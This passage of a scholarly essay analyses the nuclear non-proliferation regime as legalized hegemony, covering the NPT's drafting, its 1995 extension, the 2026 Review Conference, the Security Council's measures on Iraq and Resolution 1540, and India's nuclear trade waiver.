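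Hamidi searched the transcripts of the committee's meetings from 1962 to 1969 for passages in which delegates used "nuclear" and "non-nuclear" as identities, in an "us v. them" way, as well as to describe who had nuclear weapons. Most of the examples she found came from non-nuclear states. Polish and Swedish delegates spoke of a "non-nuclear club", and Poland's representative did not think that non-nuclear status should count as discriminatory. Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers", as if going without the bomb were a source of strength. India, Brazil and the United Arab Republic connected the label with non-alignment, the policy of staying out of both Cold War blocs. Hamidi traces the distinction to earlier United Nations resolutions that Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, put forward from 1958.

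The committee kept two classes of state, although delegates knew that the line between them was blurred. Ethiopia's representative, Mr Zelleke, noted that the technology for a peaceful explosion and for a bomb was the same, but he still objected to a ban on peaceful devices because his country might need them for development. Poland complained that NATO's plans for a shared missile force would give some Western allies a "semi-nuclear" status. Britain's delegate found a similar gap in a Soviet draft, under which a non-nuclear state might change its status just by borrowing a weapon it could not use. V. C. Trivedi of India warned against having three kinds of nation: nuclear powers, their non-nuclear allies, and the non-aligned.

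The non-aligned delegates also affected what the treaty required. An American draft of August 1965 had no disarmament article. William Foster, the chief American delegate, argued that neither the treaty nor disarmament measures should wait for the other. The non-aligned states got a disarmament clause, which became Article VI, but without the specific steps they wanted. India, which had pressed for a timetable, eventually gave way on that too.

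The phrase "nuclear apartheid" came out of the same debates. Trivedi told the committee that civil nuclear powers could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their economic development, so his main grievance was about access to peaceful technology. The word "apartheid" was especially powerful among non-aligned governments because the Bandung conference of 1955 had called for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to racial discrimination. India later used the phrase for a different purpose, to defend its own weapons tests.

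Hamidi concludes that weaker states helped build the hierarchy they complained about. By giving the lower rank a respectable meaning, they strengthened the idea that there were two ranks. She thinks the language of apartheid had the same effect, because the states that used it were often seeking recognition for themselves. She cites the political scientist Shampa Biswas, who argued in 2001 that those who speak of nuclear apartheid defend the "democratic entitlements" of sovereign states but neglect the "fundamentally undemocratic character of nuclear weapons". Biswas later added that nuclear weapons had done little for the poor of India, Pakistan, North Korea or Iran. Anghie criticizes post-colonial governments on similar grounds.

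The transcripts rule out the simplest version of the critics' account, in which the superpowers wrote the treaty and everyone else obeyed. But they are better evidence of how delegates talked than of how much those delegates influenced the treaty. A government that could neither build a bomb nor make the superpowers disarm had good reason to make the best of being non-nuclear, so its pride in that status does not show that it would have freely chosen the arrangement. Most of the present parties were also never on the committee and could only accept or refuse the finished text. Some were still colonies when it was written.

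### The 1995 extension

The superpowers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely from the start, but too many governments refused (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025, *A subtle call to greatness*). Switzerland objected in November 1967 that non-nuclear states could not accept "tying their hands indefinitely" without firm guarantees of disarmament. Italy and West Germany also opposed an unlimited term. Resistance to the treaty extended beyond the Global South because the lower class of non-nuclear states included several rich industrial countries that could probably have built a bomb.

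The compromise, Article X(2), provided that twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, a conference would decide by a majority of all parties whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, because the nuclear powers would later need their votes.

Only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the previous review conference in 1990. Under the voting rule, an extension would then have required 71 votes, so fourteen opponents could have blocked it with the same attendance. The United States wanted a much larger turnout because it expected most of the absentees to support its position. It proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states had missions, and encouraged Pacific microstates to join the treaty in time to vote. The US Department of Energy, which makes American nuclear weapons,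 paid for Palau's representative to fly in. In the end, 174 states took part.

The conference opened on 17 April 1995. Indonesia warned of "a permanent division of the world into nuclear haves and have-nots" and asked for rolling 25-year periods. Nigeria wanted a single fixed term, and Venezuela wanted a five-year extension. Mexico and Egypt also opposed the American position, and President Clinton sent both what the *New York Times* called tough messages. Just before the conference, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had mentioned the American aid package that saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned in the final week after his government dropped its opposition, a change he blamed on outside pressure.

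The American legal position further weakened the opponents, because under it a deadlock would gain them nothing. Thomas Graham, who led the American campaign, had argued since 1989 that if the conference failed to agree, the treaty would continue until the parties decided otherwise. Article X(2) gives this view some support, since both outcomes it allows are extensions and neither ends the treaty at once. On 11 May, with a clear majority in favor, the remaining opponents let the indefinite extension pass without a vote.

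They got three things in return. Review conferences would have more preparation and a stronger mandate to make recommendations. A statement of principles called for a ban on nuclear tests, a treaty against producing material for nuclear weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. A resolution supported a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. None of these commitments was legally binding. Governments later signed a test ban, but it has not come into force, and talks on the treaty covering weapons material have not begun.

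The weaker states lost the only occasion on which the nuclear powers needed their collective approval. Under Indonesia's plan, the five powers would have needed their votes again in 2020. A non-nuclear state can still withdraw by itself with three months' notice, but this is a poor substitute for a renewal vote because it would immediately raise the suspicion that the state wanted a bomb. A renewal vote would have let many states bargain together without leaving the treaty.

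Craig and colleagues attribute the result to American dominance after the Soviet collapse, when non-aligned states could no longer play one superpower off against the other. The United States also had a strong motive of its own, because nuclear weapons were the only plausible way for a weaker state to resist American conventional forces. They argue that if the United States had cared mainly about preventing proliferation as a public good, it could easily have won support with a firmer promise to disarm.

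Other scholars give more credit to diplomacy, including the package of concessions and the work of American allies. Christopher Westdal, Canada's ambassador, admitted that there had been pressure but called the idea of a nuclear-state power play "simplistic, unduly cynical, and simply wrong". As Craig and colleagues note, a Canadian delegate would have felt little of the pressure himself. But they go too far in finding it incredible that critics of the treaty could have changed their minds. A government may think a treaty unjust and still prefer it to none, and Italy told the conference that the spread of weapons to new owners had become the greater danger. The evidence of pressure is strong for Mexico and Venezuela but thinner for most other states that supported extension. Craig and colleagues concede that nobody can say whether a harder line would have produced more disarmament.

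### Disarmament at the 2026 Review Conference

Since 1995, the main opportunity to press the five nuclear-weapon states has been the conference that reviews the treaty every five years or so. The parties try to adopt its final document by consensus. In 2000 they recorded an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. Conference wording proposed by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to that undertaking. It also mentions decades of reductions in nuclear arsenals, a point in the nuclear powers' favor, along with stalled progress and a new arms race.

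The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May and ended without an agreed document. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put forward his fourth draft because he saw no consensus. He said a very important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), citing anonymous diplomats, reports that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-inspected nuclear facilities.

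Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes, since one had also caused each of the two earlier failures. A regional dispute adequately explains the deadlock, but the non-nuclear states had already lost most of the argument over disarmament before the conference deadlocked. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* records that many of them had asked for stronger wording on the special duties of the five nuclear-weapon states. Inter Press Service instead found much of the language on those states' obligations weaker in the final draft than in earlier ones. According to InDepthNews, Russia objected to the phrase "total elimination", although the five had accepted it in 2000.

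The final draft had no specific or time-bound commitments to disarm. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* blames mainly the five nuclear-weapon states for this and finds that none of them can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. The association campaigns for arms control, and the five states would certainly dispute its verdict. But it can point out that Russia and the United States have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. If Iran and the United States had settled their quarrel, the conference would probably have adopted a document that required very little of the nuclear-weapon states.

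The two classes also seem to react differently when a conference fails. Do called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". RIA Novosti reported in *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026) that Russia did not regard the missing document as a tragedy. A nuclear power can be calm about it because its legal position is the same after a failed conference as before. In *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (November 2026), Khotcholava still found the parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

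### The case for accepting the inequality

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, gave the best-known moral defense of the treaty in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). He accepted that the treaty was unequal, but argued that distributing nuclear weapons more fairly, or attempting total disarmament, would make nuclear war more likely, and that non-nuclear states have as much interest in avoiding such a war as anyone else.

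Nye attached four conditions to this defense. The weapons had to be only for self-defense, their owners had to take special care to reduce the risk of use, the order they upheld had to preserve the independence of states, and the owners had to take steps to rely on them less. These conditions make the defense much stronger, because they describe how the upper class could forfeit its claim. They also make the defense harder for the five nuclear-weapon states to use today. The lapse of all limits on the two largest arsenals is hard to reconcile with declining reliance, and a draft with no dates for disarmament further weakens their case.

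Disarmament is slow partly because a warhead is small enough to hide, and one hidden warhead matters more as the total falls. The last two or three nuclear powers would each have to trust that the others had not cheated. This is a good argument against rushing to zero, but a much weaker excuse for refusing interim steps, such as bringing the test ban into force or agreeing on the next round of cuts.

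Another defense of the treaty is that non-nuclear states benefit from each other's restraint. Brazil might want a bomb if Argentina had one, and vice versa, yet both would be safer if neither had one. Article II binds them equally, and inspections give each some assurance about the other. A government can thus benefit from the treaty even if the five nuclear-weapon states never disarm, and its neighbors' restraint may matter more to it than the conduct of a distant nuclear power. This benefit probably best explains why so many states stay in the treaty.

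Those benefits are also unequal, as Trivedi's worry about three kinds of nation suggests. Germany and Japan have neighbors restrained by the treaty and American nuclear protection as well, while Nigeria and Indonesia have no such ally. A pact of mutual restraint among non-nuclear states also does not in itself require that five other states keep their weapons. To justify those arsenals, the treaty's defenders also need Nye's claim that getting rid of the weapons would be more dangerous than leaving them where they are.

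It is also hard to tell how much the treaty has limited proliferation. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them now. But a state that never wanted the bomb gave up little by joining, so members' restraint may just reflect which states chose to join. Richard Betts, whom Hamidi quotes, held that treaties "are effects of nonproliferation, not causes of it". Iraq, Libya and North Korea all worked on nuclear weapons while they were parties to the treaty.

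Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by using statistical methods that account for states choosing whether to join. They found that ratifying the NPT was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than the count of nuclear powers, though no statistical adjustment can fully capture what a government privately intended when it joined. The finding also cannot show that the inequality was necessary, because there has never been an NPT with equal duties for comparison.

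### Do the five fit Simpson's definition?

The five nuclear-weapon states have legal privileges, as legalized hegemony requires. They can have nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty, they are exempt from compulsory inspection, and each can veto an amendment. The treaty treats them as one another's equals, although Britain's arsenal is far smaller than America's.

Recognition is less clear-cut. The treaty never states that the five may keep their weapons. It defines them "for the purposes of this Treaty" and, in Article VI, commits them to negotiate toward disarmament. A non-nuclear government can reasonably argue that in 1968 it acknowledged a fact and granted no permanent right. That probably still counts as recognition for Simpson, who asks only that minor powers accept the elite's superiority as a political fact. The indefinite extension made it harder to argue that the arrangement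 was temporary, since there was no longer a date when it might come up for renewal.

Acting in concert is the part of Simpson's definition that the five nuclear-weapon states meet least well. France and China stayed outside the treaty until 1992, so for more than twenty years two members of the privileged class had accepted none of its duties. The two superpowers did act together in the 1960s, which is enough if states can act in concert on one subject at a time. But if Craig and colleagues are right about 1995, the treaty's extension was largely the work of one dominant state, with the other four sharing only its legal position. In 2026 the five resisted disarmament commitments, but sharing an interest in keeping their weapons is not the same as running a system together. The NPT therefore fits the legal half of Simpson's definition better than the political half.

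It hardly fits anti-pluralism, his term for ranking states by their internal character. The definition in Article IX(3) depends on what a state did before a certain date. It put Mao's China in the upper class and left Sweden, Switzerland and Canada in the lower one, which no standard of civilization would have done. Political judgments about particular governments do affect which suspected weapons programs states punish, but even there, alliances have often mattered more than ideology. In the 1980s the United States tolerated Pakistan's program because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

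## Iraq and disarmament ordered by the Security Council

A state can stay out of the NPT, as India did, or leave it on three months' notice. Iraq lost that freedom in April 1991, when the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member, ordered it to give up whole classes of weapons. An American-led coalition had just driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. All five permanent members of the Council had nuclear weapons, and France and China had not yet joined the NPT, although they voted for a resolution that invited Iraq to reaffirm its obligations under the treaty.

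### What Resolution 687 required

UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of a formal cease-fire. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and the facilities for making them. It also had to give up every ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometers. A missile within that limit could reach Kuwait City from southern Iraq, but not Israel, which Iraq had hit during the war. Iraq also had to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons or any material usable in them, and to give the IAEA any such material it already had.

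Iraq had fifteen days to declare the location, amount and type of everything on the list. A new body, the Special Commission, would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones. The Special Commission could also designate undeclared sites for inspection. The Council allowed 45 days to draw up a plan for destroying the chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and another 45 to carry it out. Monitoring would then continue with no end date. In June the Council decided that Iraq should pay the full cost of destroying its weapons, as *Implements Iraqi compensation fund* records.

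To enforce these terms, the Council kept most of the trade embargo it had imposed after the invasion. Iraq could import medicine and, after notice to a UN committee, food. The ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Council approved a plan to compensate Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Any permanent member could therefore keep the ban in place by refusing to agree. The Council would review the ban on other imports every sixty days in light of "the policies and practices of the Government of Iraq", which could cover almost anything the government did.

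### Duties that no other state had

Much of this went beyond what any treaty then required. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas, but no treaty yet banned owning it. The Council urged negotiators to finish such a treaty, which opened for signature in 1993. Iraq had to destroy its chemical weapons while the United States and the Soviet Union still had the world's largest stockpiles. No general treaty limits the range of missiles. The NPT lets a non-nuclear state keep highly enriched uranium for peaceful use under inspection, but Resolution 687 denied Iraq that option. The strict timetable was also unusual, since Article VI of the NPT has no deadline.

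The closest precedent is the Treaty of Versailles. Germany, like Iraq, had lost a war that the victors blamed on it, and had to disarm under foreign inspection and pay reparations. The treaty's drafters said German disarmament would make possible a general limitation of all nations' armaments. In 1991, the Council similarly described Iraq's disarmament as "steps towards the goal" of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them.

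That passage set no obligation or deadline for any other state, and it did not name Israel, the only nuclear-armed state in the region. NPT members endorsed the zone again in 1995 as part of the bargain over extending the treaty. A conference planned for 2012 was never held, and Israel has not attended the UN talks on the zone that began in 2019. The zone still does not exist, and Arab governments can fairly complain that the Council enforced Iraq's part of the project but left the rest as an aspiration, much as NPT members did with disarmament.

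*Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (2003), by the American law professor José Alvarez, calls the invasion of Kuwait a "brazen violation" of the UN Charter. But it also says that no state "before or since" had faced restrictions on its sovereignty comparable to Iraq's for breaking international law. Alvarez connects this with the Council's selective response to breaches, especially those by permanent members and their allies. Germany and Japan lost more sovereignty in 1945, but to their conquerors rather than the United Nations. Alvarez also wrote before the Council's measures against North Korea and Iran.

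Resolution 687 fits Simpson's definition of legalized hegemony better than the NPT does. The five permanent members acted together, using powers that other states had recognized in the Charter, though Soviet weakness may explain Moscow's consent. The Council adopted the resolution by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. India, Zimbabwe, Zaire and Côte d'Ivoire voted in favor, so it was not simply a Western measure. Iraq's own consent counts for much less because, although its government accepted the terms within days, foreign troops were on Iraqi soil and the cease-fire depended on its acceptance.

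### From lawbreaker to outlaw

The Security Council imposed the weapons terms of 1991 in response to Iraq's actions. The preamble to Resolution 687 lists the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's earlier use of chemical weapons, its unprovoked missile attacks, and reports that it had tried to obtain material for a nuclear-weapons program. The preamble does not criticize Iraq's form of government, and it affirms the sovereignty and political independence of both Iraq and Kuwait.

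The resolution tied the export ban to disarmament, but the United States, which had a veto, almost at once applied a stricter test. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. The next year Congress made removing Saddam's government official policy. The American position gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

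By then American officials routinely called Iraq a rogue state. The White House's September 2002 National Security Strategy listed what such states had in common. The list included conduct, such as threatening neighbors, breaking treaties, sponsoring terrorism and seeking weapons of mass destruction. It also included judgments of character, such as the claim that rogue states rejected basic human values and hated the United States. It is hard to see how a government could prove that it no longer hated the United States, even if it stopped breaking treaties.

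Simpson's category of the outlaw state describes this mixture. Iraq's outlaw status also existed alongside great-power privilege and sovereign equality, which is consistent with the argument of *Great Powers and Outlaw States*. The permanent members could block any easing of the export ban, officials described Iraq as a rogue, and the Council kept affirming Iraq's sovereignty. Simpson's chapter *Outlaw states* places a "shift to anti-pluralism" at the end of the 1990s. It opens with NATO's fiftieth anniversary celebrations in Washington in April 1999, when the alliance was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorization.

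Yugoslavia complicates a purely colonial explanation. The Belgrade Centre for Human Rights, introducing a Serbian translation of the book, groups Serbia with Iraq, Iran and Afghanistan as an outlaw state. The grouping is the Centre's own, but it suggests that a European country can also be treated as an outlaw state.

According to Alvarez's lecture *Derecho internacional contemporáneo* (2009), State Department lawyers justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly by Security Council decisions from 1991, including Resolution 687. They argued that Iraq had broken the cease-fire terms, which revived the original authorization to use force. The resolution's final paragraph is hard to reconcile with this argument because it leaves "such further steps as may be required" to the Council itself.

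The United States and Britain never got a new resolution authorizing the war. Alvarez cites reports that the United States, in seeking one, made economic and other threats against even the weakest members of the Council. Similar pressure seems to have worked on Mexico and Venezuela at the NPT conference in 1995. In 2003 it did not produce the votes, so the smaller states on the Council could withhold approval to some extent, though they could not prevent the invasion.

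Some observers already doubted the American evidence. *The risks of policy choices*, an article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options in May 2003, found the secretary of state's material on Iraq's weapons facilities, which he had shown the Council, implausible. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of the banned weapons. The Council had lifted the general trade sanctions in May 2003, a few weeks after Saddam's government fell. In practice the change of government ended the sanctions, since the Council had not found that Iraq had disarmed, which was its condition for ending the export ban. The special restrictions on Iraq's weapons and civilian nuclear work lasted until December 2010, when the Council returned Iraq to roughly the position of other non-nuclear states.

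### Anghie's reading of the 2003 war

Anghie sees the war as the return of a civilizing mission that began with Vitoria. In his 2006 article *The Evolution of International Law*, he argues that the peoples of the Americas were almost bound to violate Vitoria's supposedly universal law, because it was based on an idealized European way of life. The law gave them very little protection once they had violated it. Vitoria held that war against pagans was perpetual, and that the victors could enslave women and children regardless of guilt. He also portrayed the Indians as people the Spanish might liberate from their own oppressive rulers.

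Nineteenth-century jurists judged a people's standing by its form of government. The Cambridge professor John Westlake wrote in 1894 that "Government is the Test of Civilization". He meant a government under which Europeans could live as they did at home, and Europeans would provide one if the local people could not.

After the First World War, Britain governed Iraq under a League of Nations mandate that was supposed to lead to independence. Anghie quotes Sir Arthur Hirtzel, a British official, who wanted an administration with Arab institutions "which we can safely leave while pulling the strings ourselves".

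Anghie finds the same elements in the war on terror. American leaders identified uncivilized enemies, many scholars argued that existing law was inadequate to deal with them, and the United States set out to turn Middle Eastern countries into peaceful democracies. To Anghie, President George W. Bush's case for invading Iraq "disconcertingly resembles" Vitoria's case for the Spanish conquest. He considers the American motive new, however, because the United States thought its physical safety depended on remaking foreign societies, which earlier empires had done mainly to exploit them economically.

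This reading fits the occupation best. In May 2003 the Council recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers. Alvarez, who keeps some distance from TWAIL, thought the Council appeared to be accepting "an essentially new form of trusteeship". He later wrote that it had implicitly allowed the occupiers to reform Iraq's institutions as far as democracy required, which the traditional law of occupation would not have permitted. Iraq, which had been a mandate in the 1920s, was again under foreign administrators who had undertaken to prepare it for self-government.

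The argument is weaker for 1991, since Resolution 687 did not ask Iraq to become a democracy or change its rulers. Anghie is more cautious in *The War on Terror and Iraq in Historical Perspective* (2005), where he claims only that the war can be seen as replicating colonial history "in certain respects". He also considers Iraq an unusually visible case of imperialism. In his view, imperialism operates mostly through international economic rules, which European governments that opposed the war also support.

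### Conduct or character

Defenders of the 1991 measures have a strong case. Iraq had tried to abolish another UN member, Kuwait, by annexing it. Kuwait had been under British protection until 1961, and small states like it need sovereign equality most. A TWAIL scholar who defends that principle for Iraq must also defend it for Kuwait.

Iraq's record also explains why the inspections were so intrusive. While it was a party to the NPT, Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment program that ordinary IAEA checks failed to detect and inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. It did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. Inspectors who visited only the sites that Iraq declared would have missed a great deal. Alvarez acknowledges that eminent international lawyers, including Oscar Schachter, defended the legality of Resolution 687. The absence of stockpiles discredited the 2003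 war, but it also supports the case for the earlier inspections and sanctions, because it suggests that they had already largely disarmed Iraq.

Defenders have to explain why similar conduct did not always get a similar response. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. The Council condemned chemical warfare but imposed no sanctions, while several Western governments were helping Iraq against Iran. Defenders also have to explain an American policy under which compliance would not have been enough. Ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in the invasion of Kuwait, suffered much of the resulting harm.

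The 1980s are a problem for critics too. The invasion of Kuwait can explain why the treatment of Saddam's government changed so abruptly, but dislike of its character cannot, because it was no more liberal in 1985 than in 1995. Critics also need to say what the Council should have done in April 1991 about a government that had just annexed its neighbor and was hiding a weapons program.

Iraq's conduct probably explains the terms of Resolution 687, and its character much of how the United States used them. The export ban could end only if the Council agreed, so one permanent member could use its veto to substitute its own conditions for the ones in the text. If the ban had instead lapsed on a fixed date unless the Council voted to renew it, a single veto could have ended it.

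### Resolution 1540 and lawmaking for every state

After ordering Iraq to disarm, the Security Council imposed weapons-control duties on all states in Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004. The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must pass and enforce laws that prohibit such groups from acquiring these weapons. They must also account for and guard dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports, with penalties for violations. The Council asked each government to report within six months to a committee made up of the Council's members.

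As Chatham House explains in its briefing on Resolution 1540, the Council first declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace. This allowed it to impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers enforcement. The Council had also used Chapter VII against Iraq, but in response to a particular war. Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that until 2001, all the Council's expanding activities were linked to specific conflicts. That year, after the September 11 attacks, Resolution 1373 created general duties to combat terrorism. Resolution 1540 later followed its model.

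Resolution 1540 is formally more equal than the NPT or Resolution 687, since the United States has to guard its materials and control its exports just as Uganda does. But the resolution also provides that nothing in it alters rights and obligations under the NPT, so the five nuclear-weapon states keep their status under that treaty. Its rules on private groups do not cover people acting under a state's lawful authority, so they do not affect official arsenals. The burden is also uneven, because a poor country with no nuclear industry still has to write export laws and train customs officers, while richer states are only invited to help.

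Alvarez objects mainly to how the Council made these rules. The Council was meant to keep the peace in particular crises, but Resolutions 1373 and 1540 bind all states, with no geographic or time limit. Governments usually create such duties by negotiating a multilateral treaty, which each can then ratify or refuse. In his account, the United States used its influence in the Council to avoid that process and chose a form of lawmaking that is unaccountable and subject to a US veto. He had earlier observed that no other international body could both make law for the whole world, overriding existing treaties, and enforce it with binding sanctions or military force. The Council also decides for itself what counts as a threat to peace.

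Others reached similar conclusions through different arguments. *Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System* (2007) argues that the Council confused its enforcement powers with its separate and limited power over arms regulation under Article 26 of the Charter, which calls for it to submit plans to the UN's members. Velásquez-Ruiz (2011), writing in a Colombian law journal, describes the Council as acquiring "a sort of hegemonic capability" to legislate.

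Alvarez supports his argument by claiming that American and British experts dominate the expert groups behind both resolutions, but the early appointments under Resolution 1373 do not show this. The first seven experts, listed in his own 2003 article, came from Austria, Australia, France, India, the Netherlands and Peru. The United States and Britain may have gained influence later or exercised it in other ways.

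The Council had a reasonable case for acting quickly. The main weapons treaties dealt chiefly with states. A new treaty covering terrorists and smugglers could have taken years, and the most careless governments could have refused to join. All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution, including Algeria, Angola, Benin, Brazil, Chile, Pakistan and the Philippines, but the other 176 members of the United Nations had no vote.

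Alvarez himself considers a purely imperial picture of the Council a caricature. Governments and courts have resisted it, particularly its financial sanctions on suspected terrorists. In the 2008 *Kadi* case, the European Court of Justice struck down the European rules applying those sanctions to the people who had sued, because they had no effective chance to defend themselves. He takes this as evidence that the Council has to make its decisions consistent with the rest of international law. *Kadi* is a constraint, but a European court imposed it to protect individuals under European law, so it offers little to a government in Africa or Asia that objects to Resolution 1540.

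A government ordered to disarm by the Security Council has fewer options than it would under the NPT. It cannot withdraw from a Council resolution while it remains in the United Nations, and any of the five permanent members can veto its repeal.

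## How India and Iran were treated differently

On 6 September 2008, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. Three weeks later, the Security Council again told Iran, which belonged to the treaty and had no nuclear weapons, to obey its orders to stop enriching uranium. Governments that supported both decisions argued that Iran had broken its promises under the treaty, while India had never made any. Critics answered that India had become a friend of the United States and Iran was its enemy. Both explanations are partly right, and it is hard to tell how much each explains.

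### India's first test and the suppliers' club

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, on 18 May 1974, in a reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided these for peaceful purposes, and India maintained that it had kept its word because the explosion was peaceful. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, 2014).

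The NPT required IAEA inspection of exported nuclear material and equipment, but it did not mention technology as such. It also did nothing to discourage exporters from selling enrichment plants, or reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicized conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states, and he chose the smaller meeting. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States negotiated in secret. In 1975 they agreed to restrain sales of the most sensitive technology and drew up a list of items that they would export only under IAEA inspection. These guidelines had no legal force. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

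French diplomats objected, as India later would, to joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves or ganging up on states outside the NPT. France was outside the treaty, as India was, but it had tested a bomb before the treaty's cut-off date, it was an American ally, and the other exporters feared that it would undercut them. Kissinger therefore promised that the group would decide everything by consensus. This gave France a veto in a group formed in response to India's test, so treaty membership clearly did not determine who made the rules.

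American officials had mixed motives. A State Department paper from July 1974 warned that an unrestrained spread of nuclear weapons would make nuclear war significantly more likely. It also warned that countries with nuclear capabilities would feel more independent and that American influence would decline. As with the rifle ban of 1890, the policy had a serious safety argument behind it and also served the interests of the powers that made it.

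The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in response to an explosion in 1974 by "a non-nuclear-weapon State", according to a history of the group that the IAEA circulates. That state was India, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where the term was defined. The NPT could not impose duties on India, but its parties could still use its categories when they decided what to sell to India.

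The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because its members disagreed about full-scope safeguards, which require a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those it built itself. It resumed meeting after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear program had gone, and in 1992 the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. India could not accept them without giving up its weapons program, so it lost access to most of the world's nuclear trade.

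### The case for India's bomb

India tested five more devices in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own two weeks later. In Resolution 1172, the Security Council condemned both countries, called on them to stop their weapons programs and join the NPT, and noted that neither could be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The Council imposed no sanctions. The United States did, but it lifted most of them within a few years.

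Jaswant Singh (1998), who advised India's prime minister on defense and foreign policy, defended India's nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that all countries' security interests were equally legitimate and that the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 had made five countries' arsenals permanent. In his account, four nuclear powers protected the area from Vancouver to Vladivostok, American guarantees extended to Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and only Africa and southern Asia had no nuclear protection. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and saw no reason why deterrence would work for the West but not for India.

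This argument was about security as well as status. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. According to Singh, China had since helped Pakistan's nuclear program in flagrant violation of the NPT, and the United States had been unable or unwilling to stop this. India had also sought international guarantees in the 1960s but got none.

Singh's legal claims were weaker. He argued that the 1996 test-ban treaty violated the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to join, because the ban could take effect only after India and 43 other named countries had ratified it. This requirement put diplomatic pressure on India but created no legal duty, and it let India keep the ban from taking effect for everyone else. Singh also wrote that India had violated no international agreement in either 1974 or 1998. He was right about 1998, but the claim about 1974 holds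 only if a nuclear explosion was a peaceful use of Canada's reactor.

Singh headed the last part of his essay "Join the Club". He wrote that being a nuclear-weapon state was an objective reality, not a status for others to grant. He offered to negotiate pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, promised no more tests, and repeated India's call for every country to disarm. He also acknowledged that India's rival, Pakistan, was now a nuclear-weapon state too. But although he had objected to an arbitrary division between nuclear haves and have-nots, his immediate remedy was for India to join the haves.

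### The 2005 deal and the 2008 waiver

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a nuclear agreement on 18 July 2005. Their joint statement, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, described India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should have the same benefits as other such states. This wording avoided the NPT's term, "nuclear-weapon state". The Arms Control Association reported that the American diplomat Nicholas Burns denied the next day that the United States was recognizing India as a nuclear-weapon state. Singh assured his parliament that the deal did not limit India's weapons program. According to Hamidi, India had sought recognition as a nuclear-weapon state but accepted being called "responsible" instead.

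In *Assessing the India Deal* (2006), Ashton Carter, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate that Bush had abruptly recognized India as a sixth "legitimate" nuclear power, a status India had wanted for thirty years.

Bush needed Congress to change American law, which it did in December 2006, and the other suppliers to change their guidelines. At a special meeting in Vienna, the suppliers adopted a statement based on an American draft, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The text adopted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) lists what India had undertaken voluntarily:

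- to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA
- to let the IAEA inspect those civilian facilities, under an agreement that the agency's board had approved that August
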